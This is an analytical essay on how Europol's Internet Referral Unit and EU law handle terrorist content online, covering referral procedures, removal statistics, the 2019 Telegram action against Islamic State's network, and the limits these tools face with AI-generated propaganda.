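# The EU Internet Referral Unit and the Removal of Terrorist Content: A Precedent for Handling AI-Generated Propaganda?

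## Who flags terrorist content in the EU, and what generated content changes

The EU Internet Referral Unit (EU IRU) is a team at Europol, the European Union's police agency, that searches public websites for terrorist material and asks the companies hosting it to take it down. It started work in July 2015, and its requests are not binding. Since June 2022, national authorities have also been able to issue binding orders to remove an item within one hour. Internet companies exchange digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos so that each can recognise files that another has removed. The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted an evaluation of the one-hour law on 30 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026).

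Referrals, removal orders and fingerprints all start from an item that somebody has already found. A person with an AI model can now make a new item for every upload, and can do so where no investigator is looking. Whether the existing system is a usable precedent for handling such items depends first on what the law counts as terrorist content.

### What counts as terrorist content

The core law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2017/541 on combating terrorism* (2017), which sets out what member states must make a crime. To commit a terrorist offence under the Directive, a person must carry out an act from a closed list, such as killing, kidnapping, releasing dangerous substances or causing extensive destruction to a transport system. The person must also have one of three aims: seriously intimidating a population, unduly compelling a government or international organisation to act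 or refrain from acting, or seriously destabilising the basic structures of a country or such an organisation. A general strike is not terrorism, even if it puts a government under heavy pressure, because striking is not on the list.

Three further offences cover propaganda, and none of them requires anyone to carry out an attack. Public provocation means spreading a message to the public with the intent to incite a listed act, where the message advocates such acts and so causes a danger that someone will commit one. The advocacy can be indirect, as in the Directive's example of glorifying terrorist acts. Recruitment means soliciting another person to commit or contribute to a listed act, or to take part in a terrorist group. Instruction, which the Directive calls "providing training", means teaching someone to make or use explosives or weapons, or some other method, knowing that the learner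 intends to use the skill for terrorism. A video that celebrates a bomber and urges viewers to do the same would be provocation, and a bomb-making manual for supporters would be instruction.

Europol's analysts apply these three offences when they decide what to flag, according to Europol's *2023 EU Internet Referral Unit Transparency Report* (2025). National authorities that issue removal orders use a related definition in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784 on addressing the dissemination of terrorist content online* (2021), usually called the TCO Regulation. That definition covers the same conduct and adds threats to commit a listed act.

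The two laws also differ in what they cover. The Directive describes what a person does, and a court needs proof of intent to convict. The TCO Regulation describes material (text, images, sound recordings, videos and live transmissions), so an official can classify a video without proving anybody's guilt. How the video was made does not matter either. An AI-generated clip that incites a bombing is terrorist content in the same way as a filmed one.

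Officials often cannot tell from an item alone whether it is terrorist content. The same footage of an attack can be terrorist content on a supporters' channel and lawful in a news report. The TCO Regulation exempts material published for education, journalism, art or research, or to counter terrorism, and it protects polemic and controversial views in public debate. Officials have to weigh the wording, the context and the potential for harm. Whether a group on the EU's terrorist list produced the material is an important factor but not a decisive one.

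This is hard to do consistently. For *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 62 officials, company staff, academics and civil-society experts, most of whom wanted a clearer definition of terrorist content. "Glorification" gave them the most trouble. Some officials said that their national law has no such concept and that they would be unsure how to apply it. Others found it straightforward only for material about a recognised terrorist group or a specific past attack. Several experts also objected that the underlying offences are poorly suited to quick administrative decisions, because legislators designed them for criminal courts, which have the time and procedures to establish intent. Officials told FRA that they respond by ordering removal only in clear-cut cases. The interviews record how practitioners see their own work and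 cannot measure how often authorities get cases wrong, but they do suggest that applying the definition takes judgement and that two competent people may reach different decisions.

The TCO Regulation also applies only to material that a service makes available to "a potentially unlimited number of persons", a limit that matters a good deal for AI. This includes material in groups that admit anyone who registers, but not in groups where a human decides whom to admit. The law does not cover email or private messaging.

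### Propaganda that the definition leaves out

Much hostile propaganda does not incite a listed act, recruit anyone or teach a technique. People would call some of it extremist, but the European Commission's current agenda against terrorism, *ProtectEU* (2026), points out that EU law does not define violent extremism. Europol's unit has a mandate to flag violent extremist material as well as terrorist material, but it justifies each request by referring to one of the Directive's offences.

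State influence campaigns are even further from the definition of terrorist content. If a foreign government pays for a thousand accounts to spread an invented story about a candidate, the story may damage an election, but it is not provocation, recruitment or instruction, so no authority can issue a one-hour removal order against it under the TCO Regulation. The EU relies instead on the Digital Services Act (DSA), its general law on the duties of online platforms and search engines, which requires the largest services to assess and reduce risks to elections. A Code of Conduct on Disinformation accompanies that duty. On 10 November 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on updated election guidelines for these services, with a focus on generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026). Such guidelines concern how a platform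 runs its service as a whole and do not give officials the power to order the removal of a particular misleading video within an hour.

The EU has no equivalent system for removing influence campaigns, which follows fairly directly from how the terrorism rules work. Those rules draw their legitimacy from criminal law, because an official can point to an offence. A misleading or divisive political message is often not an offence, and foreign sponsorship alone does not make it one. To remove such messages item by item, officials would need another test, perhaps of truth or hidden sponsorship, and they would be applying it to political speech.

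The two categories overlap. The Commission reports that Russia-linked actors have spread violent extremist narratives in Europe as part of their influence activity. If one of those messages incites a bombing, it is terrorist content regardless of who paid for it.

### The actors

Several bodies with different powers are involved in removal. Europol's unit finds and flags material but cannot compel anyone to remove it. National authorities can also flag material, and only they can issue removal orders. FRA found that, depending on the country, the authority may be a police force, an intelligence service, a prosecutor or a media regulator, and that in a few countries a court takes part. Since July 2023, national authorities have been able to send both referrals and removal orders through PERCI, a system that Europol runs. Hosting providers, which store material at their users' request, include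 social networks, video sites and file-sharing services. They decide for themselves what to do with a referral but must obey a removal order. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs the shared database of fingerprints. Model providers, the companies that develop AI models and offer them to users or other firms, are new to this system. The TCO Regulation applies to services that store users' material, a description that fits chatbots poorly. EU regulators have nonetheless begun to treat the largest chatbot somewhat like a platform, a step that Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reported on 31 August 2026.

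### An edited copy and a generated version

Suppose a town library publishes a poster for its spring book sale, with a drawing of a fox reading on a pile of novels. A visitor saves the image, crops off the bottom edge, brightens the colours and posts it online. The result is an edited copy, a changed file that derives from the library's original and still shows recognisably the same fox. Software can often match the two using a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone slightly alters an image, video or sound.

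A second visitor asks an image generator for a cheerful poster about the sale. The result, a generated version, shows an owl pushing a wheelbarrow of books under a new slogan in different lettering. It carries the same message as the library's poster but uses nothing from the library's file. The visitor can repeat the request as often as they like and get a hedgehog, then a lighthouse. Comparing any of these with the fox doesn't help, because they have no picture in common.

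The distinction is not perfectly sharp. If the visitor asks the generator to redraw only the background and leave the fox alone, a fingerprint might or might not match the result. And if the owl poster becomes popular, others will crop it and save it again. Fingerprinting works on those edited copies as well as it did on the fox, provided that someone has found the owl and entered it in the database.

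People could always draw a new poster by hand, but AI makes it much faster. Someone who needs hours to make a new version will mostly recirculate the old one, so a system that catches old files will catch much of what they spread. They have little reason to reuse anything if AI can produce a new version in seconds.

A removal order under the TCO Regulation must contain the exact web address of the item. The regulation also requires hosting providers to report how they address the "reappearance" of material they have already removed. The Commission wants better detection to stop identified terrorist content from resurfacing elsewhere, and Europol is to build a European database of content fingerprints for this purpose. These measures all depend on someone having already identified the item, which is impossible for a newly generated version because it has not appeared before.

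The authorities are also at a disadvantage because making material easier to produce does not reduce the work of assessing it. The definition of terrorist content depends on context, so Europol's experts assess material by hand, and some national officials consult lawyers or other institutions before they decide.

Generated content also originates in a private session between a user and a model. Until the user posts it, there is no public page for an analyst to find and no URL to put in a removal order. At that stage, the model provider may be the only outsider able to notice it. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machine, there may be no outsider who can.

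Some generated material may also stay outside the rules after it becomes public. In *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) draw on a comparison of how jihadist, extreme-right, misogynist and nihilistic groups use AI. They argue that AI-generated extremist content falls below the thresholds at which platforms and regulators act, because many of those thresholds are based on obvious names and slogans or on a narrow set of harms such as attack planning and direct incitement. They propose closer exchange between AI companies, platforms and outside researchers, which could help people recognise such material sooner. However, some of the material they describe may be lawful, and recognising it sooner would not make it terrorist content.

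### Four questions for every case

A system built to remove known items from public pages thus has to deal with items that are cheap, new and made in private. How far it can do so will differ from one tool to the next, and the same four questions make the tools comparable:

- What does the measure act on? It may be a web address, a file and its near copies, a user's account, or the behaviour of a model.
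- Who decides? A police analyst, a national authority, a company employee and a piece of software answer to different people, and they make different mistakes.
- What does one decision cost? This includes staff time and legal work, and also the harm to someone whose lawful post disappears by mistake.
- What does the decision do to the next version? It may do nothing, it may stop copies of the same file, or it may make further versions harder to produce or to spread.

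The tools differ most clearly on the last question, as the library's posters show. Removing the cropped fox poster from one web page leaves every other copy online. Adding it to a fingerprint database can stop those copies on every service that checks the database, but it doesn't stop the owl poster. Instructing the image generator to refuse posters for the book sale would also cover owl and hedgehog posters that nobody has requested yet. However, it would block the librarian's requests too, and it would have no effect on a visitor who runs a different model at home.

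## How Europol's unit refers content to platforms

Referrals are the mildest of the EU's removal tools, because a company that receives one may leave the item online. European officials borrowed the method from the British police in 2015, and their reasons are still central to the dispute about it.

### Origins in 2015

In a discussion paper dated 17 January 2015, *EU CTC input for the preparation of the informal meeting*, the EU Counter-Terrorism Coordinator, who advises EU governments, recommended that they copy Britain's Counter-Terrorism Internet Referral Unit. The terrorist attacks in Paris had begun ten days earlier. British officers had been reporting material to internet companies for almost five years, and the companies had removed 72,000 items after agreeing that the items broke their rules. The Coordinator suggested that Europol could help countries without such a unit.

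Europol already kept Check-the-Web, an electronic library of jihadist propaganda for police forces. Officials planned to extend it into a referral unit, according to the BBC's *EU plans new team to tackle cyber-terrorism*, and argued that the "sheer volume" of material required countries to pool their resources. Justice and interior ministers agreed to the plan on 12 March 2015 and asked Europol to have the unit operational by July (Council of the European Union, 2015), a deadline Europol met.

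In December 2015 the European Commission launched the EU Internet Forum, where governments, Europol and internet companies discuss terrorist use of the internet. The Forum cannot order companies to remove content. In a press release on the unit's first anniversary, Europol described its work in the Forum as promoting industry "self-regulation". Companies would write and apply their own rules, and the unit would tell them about breaches and about how terrorist groups were using their services. This needed no new law, so the unit could start within four months of the ministers' decision. EU legislators did not adopt the binding one-hour removal order until 2021.

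In 2016 the unit also began flagging advertisements by migrant smugglers, and in October 2021 it set up a specialised team for right-wing terrorist and violent extremist material. Europol lists four teams within the unit, only one of which analyses propaganda and makes referrals. The others support internet investigations, develop technical tools and run SIRIUS, a project that helps investigators obtain electronic evidence.

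### One referral from start to finish

Suppose an Islamic State supporter uploads a video to a file-sharing site. The video praises the man behind a recent attack in Europe and urges viewers to follow his example.

The unit's analysts search public sources for terrorist content, and member states can also ask them to refer particular items. Since the analysts can't watch everything, they work from a list of priorities. According to Europol's *2021 EU Internet Referral Unit Transparency Report* (2022), the priority jihadist groups that year were Islamic State, al-Qaeda and Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an armed group from Syria, together with their affiliates and supporters. Analysts gave preference to material about attacks, statements by leading figures and anything from the groups' "official" media outlets. They also looked for themes such as encouragement of lone attackers in Europe, propaganda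 in European languages and instructions for making explosives. The supporter's video would rank high because it concerns a recent attack. A video by an unknown group that has carried out no attacks might go unnoticed for much longer.

An expert then watches the video and assesses it by hand against three texts:

- the annex to the Europol Regulation that lists the crimes Europol may deal with, which include terrorism
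- the 2017 Directive on combating terrorism, under which this video looks like public provocation
- the terms of service of the site where the video appeared

A post that breaks a site's rules but fits no terrorist offence should fail this assessment. Even when the video clearly fits an offence, the analyst has little with which to persuade the site to remove it if the site's rules allow it or the group's supporters run the site.

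Before sending a referral, the unit has to consider whether removal would spoil an investigation. If a national police force is secretly following the uploader, a takedown could warn him, so police may sometimes prefer to leave terrorist content online for a while. In 2021 Europol and national units handled referrals through a shared application, which helped them avoid duplicate requests and interference with investigations. National authorities have since moved to PERCI.

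The referral contains the video's web address, the expert's assessment, and a request that the company review the video under its own terms. The assessment includes the offence the video appears to constitute. An analyst can list several addresses in one referral, but the referral doesn't cover copies at other addresses.

Europol's authority to send such a request comes from Article 4(1)(m) of the Europol Regulation, the 2016 law that sets out the agency's tasks. It allows Europol to support member states against terrorism and other listed crimes by referring internet content to online services for "voluntary assessment" against their own terms and conditions. The Regulation has applied only since May 2017, so for its first 22 months the unit relied on the ministers' request and an older Council decision on Europol's general tasks.

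The company's staff then decide whether to remove the video, leave it up or ignore the message. During the negotiations on the Regulation, Europol argued that a company such as Facebook should be able to answer a referral by pointing out other accounts that belonged to the same person, according to a Council document quoted in Statewatch's *EU*. Such a reply could be more useful to investigators than the removal.

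Europol keeps the video whether or not the company removes it. Analysts import assessed material into Check-the-Web, a library that police in the member states and some partner countries can consult, along with the unit's analysis. By spring 2016 it held about 11,500 items. Investigators can use it to study a group's output after the public versions have gone, and analysts use it to follow changes in the groups' themes and methods. The public and outside researchers cannot access the library.

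### What the annual figures count

Europol has published several totals for this work, but they describe different stages of the procedure.

| Period | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 to spring 2016 | 7,364 | Items that the unit found and assessed |
| July 2015 to spring 2016 | 6,399 | Items that it referred to companies |
| July 2015 to July 2016 | Over 11,000 | Messages that it assessed and processed for referral, on some 31 platforms |
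| 2019 | 25,453 | Terrorist or violent extremist items that it assessed |
| 2023 | 16,082 | Unique items that it judged suitable for referral, on 133 platforms |

Europol's figures for spring 2016, reported to the Council's committee on internal security, show that analysts referred 87% of the material they assessed. They held back the rest because it failed the assessment or because an investigation was under way. The 2019 total comes from *EU Internet Referral Unit Transparency Report for 2019* (Riehle, 2020), which also lists 831 items on illegal immigration services. In the table, the 2019 figure covers everything that analysts assessed, while the 2023 figure covers only what they found referable, so the drop of a third between them does not show that the unit's work shrank.

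Counting web addresses produces different totals again, because one recording can be posted at hundreds of them. In a single campaign against terrorist audio propaganda, Europol and 13 countries referred 17,298 addresses, according to World Border Congress' *Europol coordinates largest referral action targeting terrorist audio propaganda*. That is more than the number of unique items for all of 2023, but the two figures don't show how many different recordings were involved. Separately, national authorities sent almost 190,000 referrals through PERCI between July 2023 and October 2026, according to The Brussels Times.

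Europol also publishes these figures late. Its *2022 EU Internet Referral Unit Transparency Report* (2024) came out more than a year after the period it covers, and the 2023 edition followed in 2025. As of December 2026, Europol appears to have published no later edition, and therefore no annual total for 2024 or 2025, when generative AI became much better and much more widely used.

The total for 2023 averages about 44 items a day. Europol does not publish how long an analyst spends on each, but someone has to watch or read the item, often in a foreign language, match it to an offence, check the rules of one of 133 platforms and write an assessment. If this took half an hour on average, which is only an assumption, 44 items would fill the working day of three analysts. The analysts' time needed also rises in proportion to the number of items.

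### What a removal rate leaves out

Companies have complied with most referrals for which Europol has published results. The spring 2016 report gave a success rate of 95%, and by July 2016 the rate was 91.4%. It is not quite clear what the second figure is a share of. Europol's press release applied it to "the total content", but the unit's first-year report gave it as the share of referrals after which companies removed the material. Statewatch, a civil-liberties organisation that publishes internal EU documents, quotes that report in *Europol* (2016). The two versions agree only if the unit referred all 11,000 messages it had processed. The version based on referrals makes more sense, because a company cannot comply with a request it never received.

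Even with the denominator settled, the rate measures only whether material disappeared from a particular address, not how many people had already seen it. A video that the company removed after 50,000 views counts the same as one it removed before anyone watched. Europol's stated aim in 2016 was to act during the "viral" phase of propaganda, when it spreads fastest, so the timing of a removal should matter a great deal. The first-year report describes removals as swift but doesn't give a number of hours.

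The 91.4% removal rate also covers only the companies that the unit approached. In its first year, the unit identified more than 70 platforms that terrorist groups were using but sent referrals to about 31. Companies that already talk to Europol are probably more willing to remove content than the others, so the rate across all platforms would probably have been lower. The 2023 report gives no removal rate, so it is impossible to tell whether compliance held up as the number of platforms rose to 133.

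Re-uploads are a more basic problem. By 2016 Europol's analysts were often finding the same content uploaded several times, and Europol was pressing companies to filter uploads automatically. If the supporter in the example posts his video again an hour later, the removal rate stays at 100% even though the video is back online. An analyst must find and refer it again, although the second assessment should be quick because the item is already in Check-the-Web. A generated version needs a full assessment of its own.

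Investigation may do more than removal to prevent new versions of propaganda. The unit tries to identify what Europol calls core disseminators, who spread most of the propaganda, and to help national police prosecute them. An arrest can end a person's output whether they were copying old videos or generating new ones. In 2019 the unit supported 251 operations in member states, according to Riehle. That number includes operational support of all kinds, so we can't tell from it how many disseminators were stopped.

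Finally, a high removal rate is weak evidence that referrals are accurate. If an analyst refers a journalist's report by mistake and the company deletes it without looking closely, the deletion still raises the rate. Europol's 2023 report gives no figures for referrals that companies rejected, that Europol withdrew or that users successfully contested. Without those figures, a rate above 90% could mean that the analysts are nearly always right, but it could also mean that companies rarely challenge the police.

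### Police requests and private rules

Critics object that referrals let the police have speech removed that no court has found illegal. A government normally has to pass a law to forbid a statement, and people can challenge that law in court. A company can forbid the same statement in its terms of service without any of this. If police officers can have a post removed by citing those terms, they can suppress speech that they have no legal power to forbid.

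The EU Counter-Terrorism Coordinator, who proposed the unit, provided the strongest evidence for the objection when he recommended flagging content that breached platforms' terms "and not necessarily national legislation". He presented this as an advantage because such terms "often go further than national legislation" and could help reduce the amount of radicalising material online.

The unit's procedure is narrower than that proposal. Analysts must match each item to a terrorist offence as well as to the platform's terms, so they should not refer a post that is merely offensive. The company can still refuse to remove what they refer.

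The criminal-law assessment does limit what analysts may refer, but the same unit that wants the material removed carries out the assessment, whereas a criminal court would hear the other side. Europol's experts presumably also face the uncertainty over "glorification" that national officials described to FRA. The European Parliament scrutinises Europol and the European Data Protection Supervisor checks how it handles personal data, but neither rules on whether a particular video was terrorist content.

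How voluntary referrals are depends on how free companies feel to refuse them. Under the DSA, a hosting provider is not liable for a user's illegal material as long as it does not know about it, and it must act promptly once it does. A message from a police agency that gives an exact address and names an offence may well count as knowledge. Companies also had reason to expect legislation if they did not cooperate. In the same paper of January 2015, the Coordinator asked the Commission to examine legal ways of removing illegal content, and binding orders eventually followed. But compliance was not automatic, as between 5% and 9% of referrals in the first year did not lead to removal. Europol did not report how many of these referrals were deliberately refused and how many went unanswered.

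Someone whose lawful post is removed is in a weak position in either case. The DSA requires platforms to give reasons for a removal, and all but the smallest must handle complaints, including about removals under their own terms. But the company reviews its own decision, and the process produces no finding on whether Europol's analyst was right to call the post terrorist content.

The objection therefore seems stronger against the lack of outside checks than against the choice of material. The published figures do not show that the unit often refers lawful speech, but they would look much the same if it did. An independent reviewer with access to Check-the-Web could examine a random sample of referrals, including those that companies refused, and publish the error rate. Unlike the removal rate, this would directly test the quality of the unit's assessments.

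A newer version of the dispute concerns "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports of illegal content platforms must handle with priority under the DSA. Brussels Signal's *Brussels is finishing its censorship machine* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that police referral units and Europol may hold this status. The law requires flaggers to be independent of platforms but not of governments. The article concludes that a ministry can get its removal requests prioritised without the safeguards that apply to formal orders. The complaint about independence is fair, but priority means that the platform must look at the report sooner, and the platform still decides whether to remove the content. Trusted flaggers also report content as illegal, so this route gives the police less room to rely on platforms' private rules than an ordinary referral does.

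The scope of referrals may soon widen. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a law to replace the Europol Regulation. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would keep referrals of terrorist and violent extremist content and still bar Europol from using coercive measures. It would also allow referrals in an "online crisis situation", defined as the spread of content from a recent real-world event that depicts harm to people or calls for imminent harm. This definition mentions neither terrorism nor any criminal offence, so it would cover footage of a shooting that a bystander filmed and posted as a warning. If the Parliament and the Council adopt the text unchanged, the defence that every referral rests on a criminal-law assessment will depend on Europol's internal practice, because the definition will not require one.

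## Referral Action Days and where the propaganda went next

A few times a year, Europol and a group of national police forces concentrate their referrals on one theme or one platform. Europol calls such a campaign a Referral Action Day, although some run for weeks. Companies can refuse these requests, but a company that has planned a campaign with the police may go further than usual and also remove the accounts behind the material. Telegram removed accounts in Islamic State's network this way in November 2019, and researchers have measured the results.

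### How a campaign works

Europol and national referral units held their first joint action in 2016. It lasted 48 hours and targeted accounts that terrorist groups used for recruitment and propaganda, according to a Europol press release quoted by Statewatch.

A thematic campaign covers one subject on many services. In 2021 Europol ran one on right-wing terrorist propaganda and another on advertisements for illegal travel from Belarus. In a platform-specific campaign, investigators search a single service with the company's cooperation, as they did that year with the Internet Archive, an online library that accepts uploads. Afterwards they discuss with the company how terrorists use its service and how the company could detect terrorist material itself. A thematic campaign reaches more services but gives Europol less chance to change how any one of them moderates content.

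Most of the work for a Referral Action Day takes place beforehand. Europol reported that for a campaign on audio propaganda in March 2026, investigators from 13 countries spent weeks collecting links to speeches, songs and chants. Europol merged their lists and checked that no referral would disturb a current investigation. On 3 March the participants referred the links to 40 platforms, and 77% of the material was gone by the time Europol announced the results. The recordings ran to more than 1,100 hours, or about six months of full-time listening, though many of the links may have led to copies.

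### The Telegram action of November 2019

Telegram is a messaging app on which anyone can run a channel and send posts to its subscribers. Islamic State began moving there in late 2015, while Twitter was suspending more and more of the group's supporters. In April 2018 police took down the group's web infrastructure, which forced its propagandists to rely heavily on social media and messaging apps, according to Eurojust's *EU judicial and law enforcement authorities join forces to disrupt terrorist propaganda* (2019).

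Telegram had been banning Islamic State channels on its own since at least 2016, but it joined Europol's campaigns only in 2018. At first its staff only watched how the police detected and identified terrorist content, according to *Migration Moments* (2020), a report from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology.

An anonymous member of the EU IRU described the preparations in an interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. The unit normally starts from a media file and flags the web addresses where it appears, without investigating the accounts that posted it. For this action, it worked with Telegram to map the network of core disseminators. Meanwhile, prosecutors and police in several countries were pursuing the group's servers and operatives, and the participants timed the two efforts to reinforce each other.

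The campaign opened at Europol's headquarters on 21 November. It was the sixteenth Referral Action Day, and nine companies took part, including Google, Twitter, Instagram and Dropbox (Kuner, 2019). Over four days, Europol and 12 member states referred more than 26,000 items. Spanish police also arrested a man they suspected of being a core disseminator.

In response, Telegram removed 2,096 accounts and bots on 22 November and 2,959 the next day, compared with a normal 200 to 300 a day, according to company figures reported in the BBC's *Europol disrupts Islamic State propaganda machine*. Dividing these removals by the 26,000 items would not give a success rate, because the 26,000 covers nine companies and includes videos and publications as well as accounts.

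Telegram also chose its targets well. It deleted the accounts of administrators who ran dozens of channels copying the output of the Nashir News Agency, which published Islamic State's official propaganda, and those channels stopped overnight. The few channels that survived advertised replacements, but Telegram quickly removed most of those too. The number of deletions is a poor guide to the damage, because Telegram had deleted even more accounts on one day in December 2018 (3,276), yet the BBC judged the effect of the November action to be far greater.

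### Deleting posts and breaking up channels

Suppose a channel has 5,000 subscribers and posts a new video. If Telegram deletes only the video, the operator can upload it again, or post a different one, and all 5,000 people will receive it. If Telegram deletes the channel and the operator's account, he may still have the video, but he has lost his means of reaching those people. He must open a new channel and tell them where it is without alerting Telegram's moderators.

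Removing accounts works equally well against AI-generated propaganda, because making a new video in seconds doesn't bring back an operator's subscribers.

The best evidence on Telegram comes from Amarasingam, Maher and Winter, in *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration*. They compared the November 2019 action with an earlier Europol action in October 2018, using 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups. The 2018 action had only a modest effect. After the 2019 action, both original and forwarded posts dropped sharply, and activity was still low at the time of writing. The channels that jihadists created after each action also had very different careers:

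| | After October 2018 | After November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| New channels | 12 | 105 |
| Average lifespan | 302 days | 14 days |
| Average posts per day | 4.6 | 56.8 |

The lifespans overstate how effective the second action was, because the later channels posted twelve times as fast, presumably because their operators expected to lose them. Multiplying average lifespan by average posting rate gives roughly 800 posts for a channel created after the 2019 action, compared with 1,400 for one created after the 2018 action, and there were many more of the later channels. The fall in posts across the whole network is better evidence because it includes posts from the replacement channels.

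Amarasingam and colleagues attribute the short lifespans to sustained pressure and conclude that removals work when platforms and police coordinate them, sustain them and combine them with investigations. Their comparison can't show how much each measure contributed, because the deletions, the arrest and the work against servers came close together. The action very probably caused most of the sharp drop that came straight after it. Islamic State's official output had also been shrinking for years, but a gradual decline would not explain such a sudden change.

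Twitter provides a second case, which allows a comparison between removing links and removing accounts. In *Disrupting Daesh*, first published in 2017, Conway, Khawaja, Lakhani and colleagues tracked 722 openly pro-Islamic State accounts, each with at least one follower, between February and April of that year. For comparison, they also tracked 451 accounts that supported other jihadist groups, including the Taliban and Hayat Tahrir al-Sham.

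Twitter eventually suspended 63% of the Islamic State accounts and 36% of the other jihadist accounts. It suspended more than a quarter of the Islamic State accounts within five days of their creation, compared with fewer than 1% of the others. The median Islamic State account had 14 followers, down from 177 in 2014. During the same period, the other jihadists on the site had 13 times as many followers as the Islamic State supporters.

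The true rate of suspension was probably even higher. Twitter removed some accounts before the researchers could record them, and Conway and Lakhani, in *Islamic State's Twitter network is decimated*, put the total loss at probably more than 90%. But the study counted only accounts that openly showed their allegiance. Some supporters had switched to meaningless names and pictures, so part of the apparent collapse may have been supporters hiding. Hiding from moderators also makes supporters harder for sympathisers to find, however, and the researchers concluded that the community had almost ceased to exist.

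Removing individual links did much less. Islamic State released a new batch of propaganda every day and stored it on dozens of other sites. When the researchers checked links from early April 2017 about a week later, the sites had taken down 72% of the material. But the average number of new links rose from 42 a day in February to 52 in April, and anyone who looked on the right day could still find the latest batch.

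Suspending accounts had little effect on this daily distribution either. On 3 April, the researchers found 153 accounts that sent out links to that day's propaganda. Fifty of them were throwaway accounts created that evening for the purpose, and they had no followers, so their owners had almost nothing to lose if they were suspended. By midnight the next day, only 35% of the 153 accounts survived, but a similar number of new accounts had already begun to distribute the next batch.

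The evidence therefore favours breaking up networks over deleting individual items, but only where an account has an audience that is hard to rebuild. Wrongly deleting an account is also a more serious mistake than wrongly deleting an item, because it blocks anything its owner might have posted there later.

The same approach is harder to apply to a website that a group runs itself. Counter Terror Business reported that in a 2021 campaign, Europol asked domain registrars and hosting companies to review 50 jihadist websites, and they suspended 21 (42%). Companies remove individual posts at a far higher rate. Owners of suspended sites may also find another host, although they then have to tell their readers the new address.

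### Did the audience simply move?

Opponents of removal have long argued that it only pushes terrorists from one platform to another. Islamic State's supporters did move from Twitter to Telegram, and after November 2019 they experimented with Rocket.Chat, TamTam, Hoop Messenger and nandbox, and even returned to Twitter. Some tried chat services designed for blockchain developers, according to CyberScoop. The Europol official told CTC that the unit had expected this because it had already seen supporters testing alternatives in 2018.

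But moving could cancel out the effect of removal only if the audience followed, and each move made that harder. Telegram had fewer users than Twitter, and people needed a phone number to register and often a time-limited invitation to enter a channel. A Twitter user could come across propaganda while following a popular hashtag, whereas a Telegram user usually had to look for it. The services that supporters tried after 2019 were smaller still. Islamic State had opened its own Rocket.Chat server after an earlier disruption, but the BBC observed that its accounts there had posted nothing since 5 November, more than two weeks before the action began.

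Supporters disagreed about what to do. The BBC found that most intended to stay on Telegram, while The Wire reported that the overwhelming majority recommended decentralised services, which no single company controls. Both described a search for a replacement, and The Wire judged that the group was struggling to find one. Finding one would not have solved the problem of trust. According to the Europol official, nobody could be sure who was behind the new channels using Islamic State's brands, and propagandists were warning followers against particular platforms and outlets.

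Amarasingam and colleagues found that jihadists on Telegram posted more links to other services after the weaker action in 2018, but far fewer after the stronger one in 2019. A mild disruption may therefore push people to other services while leaving their channels intact to advertise the new addresses, whereas deleting the channels also removes that means of advertising.

The size of the remaining audience is less certain. An Islamic State video released in early November 2019 had 37,000 views on Telegram, while one from its West African branch in January 2020 had more than 21,000, according to GNET (2020). That suggests a fall of about two-fifths, but the videos came from different producers and might have attracted different audiences. GNET also saw signs that the decline was levelling off. In a later analysis, GNET (2020) found that supporters had kept a presence on Telegram despite nearly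 half a year of continuous pressure. These findings contradict WNYC's headline, *Islamic State 'Not Present On The Internet Anymore' Following European Operation*, but they are compatible with a large loss of audience.

None of these studies measured the total audience across all services before and after the action, so they can't rule out that many people followed the group to places where researchers weren't looking, though they make it unlikely that everyone did. The objection is more persuasive about the committed core. Conway and Lakhani warned that Telegram's smaller community might be more dedicated than Twitter's, and therefore more dangerous.

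Researchers at George Washington University preferred to confine Islamic State supporters to the margins of a known platform rather than chase them to services that are harder to monitor, according to *Report details how Islamic State supporters use Telegram* (2019). A pro-Islamic State media group threatened that the removals would drive jihadists out of the authorities' sight. The Europol official replied that disruption creates new investigative leads. This has some precedent, since servers that Spanish police seized in 2017 helped to identify radicalised individuals in 133 countries. Neither side has shown how many leads the police gained or lost through the Telegram action. Leaving the channels alone would have preserved a source of intelligence but also left their operators free to recruit.

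The results also apply mainly to the group that the police and the companies targeted. *Telegram* (2020), published by the British anti-extremism organisation HOPE not hate, found that far-right terrorist propaganda continued to spread on the app with little resistance. Conway and colleagues found the same uneven treatment on Twitter. Telegram's willingness to dismantle Islamic State's network did not extend to others, though this doesn't show that the action against Islamic State failed.

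### Campaigns since 2023

Recent campaigns have covered more ideologies and more types of service, and Europol has mostly reported them as numbers of links.

| Campaign | Date | Countries | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 28 September 2023 | 11 | 2,145 items |
| Gaming services | 13 November 2025 | 8 | About 6,580 links |
| Audio propaganda | 3 March 2026 | 13 | 17,298 links |
| Iran's Revolutionary Guard | February to April 2026 | 19 | 14,200 links |
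| The Com | June and July 2026 | 9 | About 4,340 links |
| Extremist role-playing in games | Announced 3 November 2026 | 16 | Over 9,000 links |

Some announcements also confuse referral with removal. The Spanish government press release *Spain and Europol lead the removal of more than 2,000 TikToks* (La Moncloa, 2023) describes the TikTok campaign as a removal, but its text says police forwarded 2,145 items to TikTok "for review". Europol likewise called them items for voluntary review, and added that TikTok proactively removed 95% of violent extremist content. A company spokesperson's comment in the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí join EU operation to counter extremist content on TikTok* suggests that the 95% is a share of the content TikTok removed, so undetected material would not lower the figure.

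The gaming campaign shows why a single item of content can be hard to isolate. More than 5,400 of the links led to jihadist content and 1,070 to violent right-wing material. Europol said that people may record a scene inside a game, add extremist slogans, chants or music, and post the result on an ordinary social network. Removing the post doesn't affect the game, so somebody can record another scene there. The November 2026 campaign focused more closely on the communities involved. According to The Brussels Times' *Violent role-playing in games flagged as tool for terrorism, Europol informs* (2026), players recreated terrorist organisations inside games, took on the roles of their members and re-enacted attacks.

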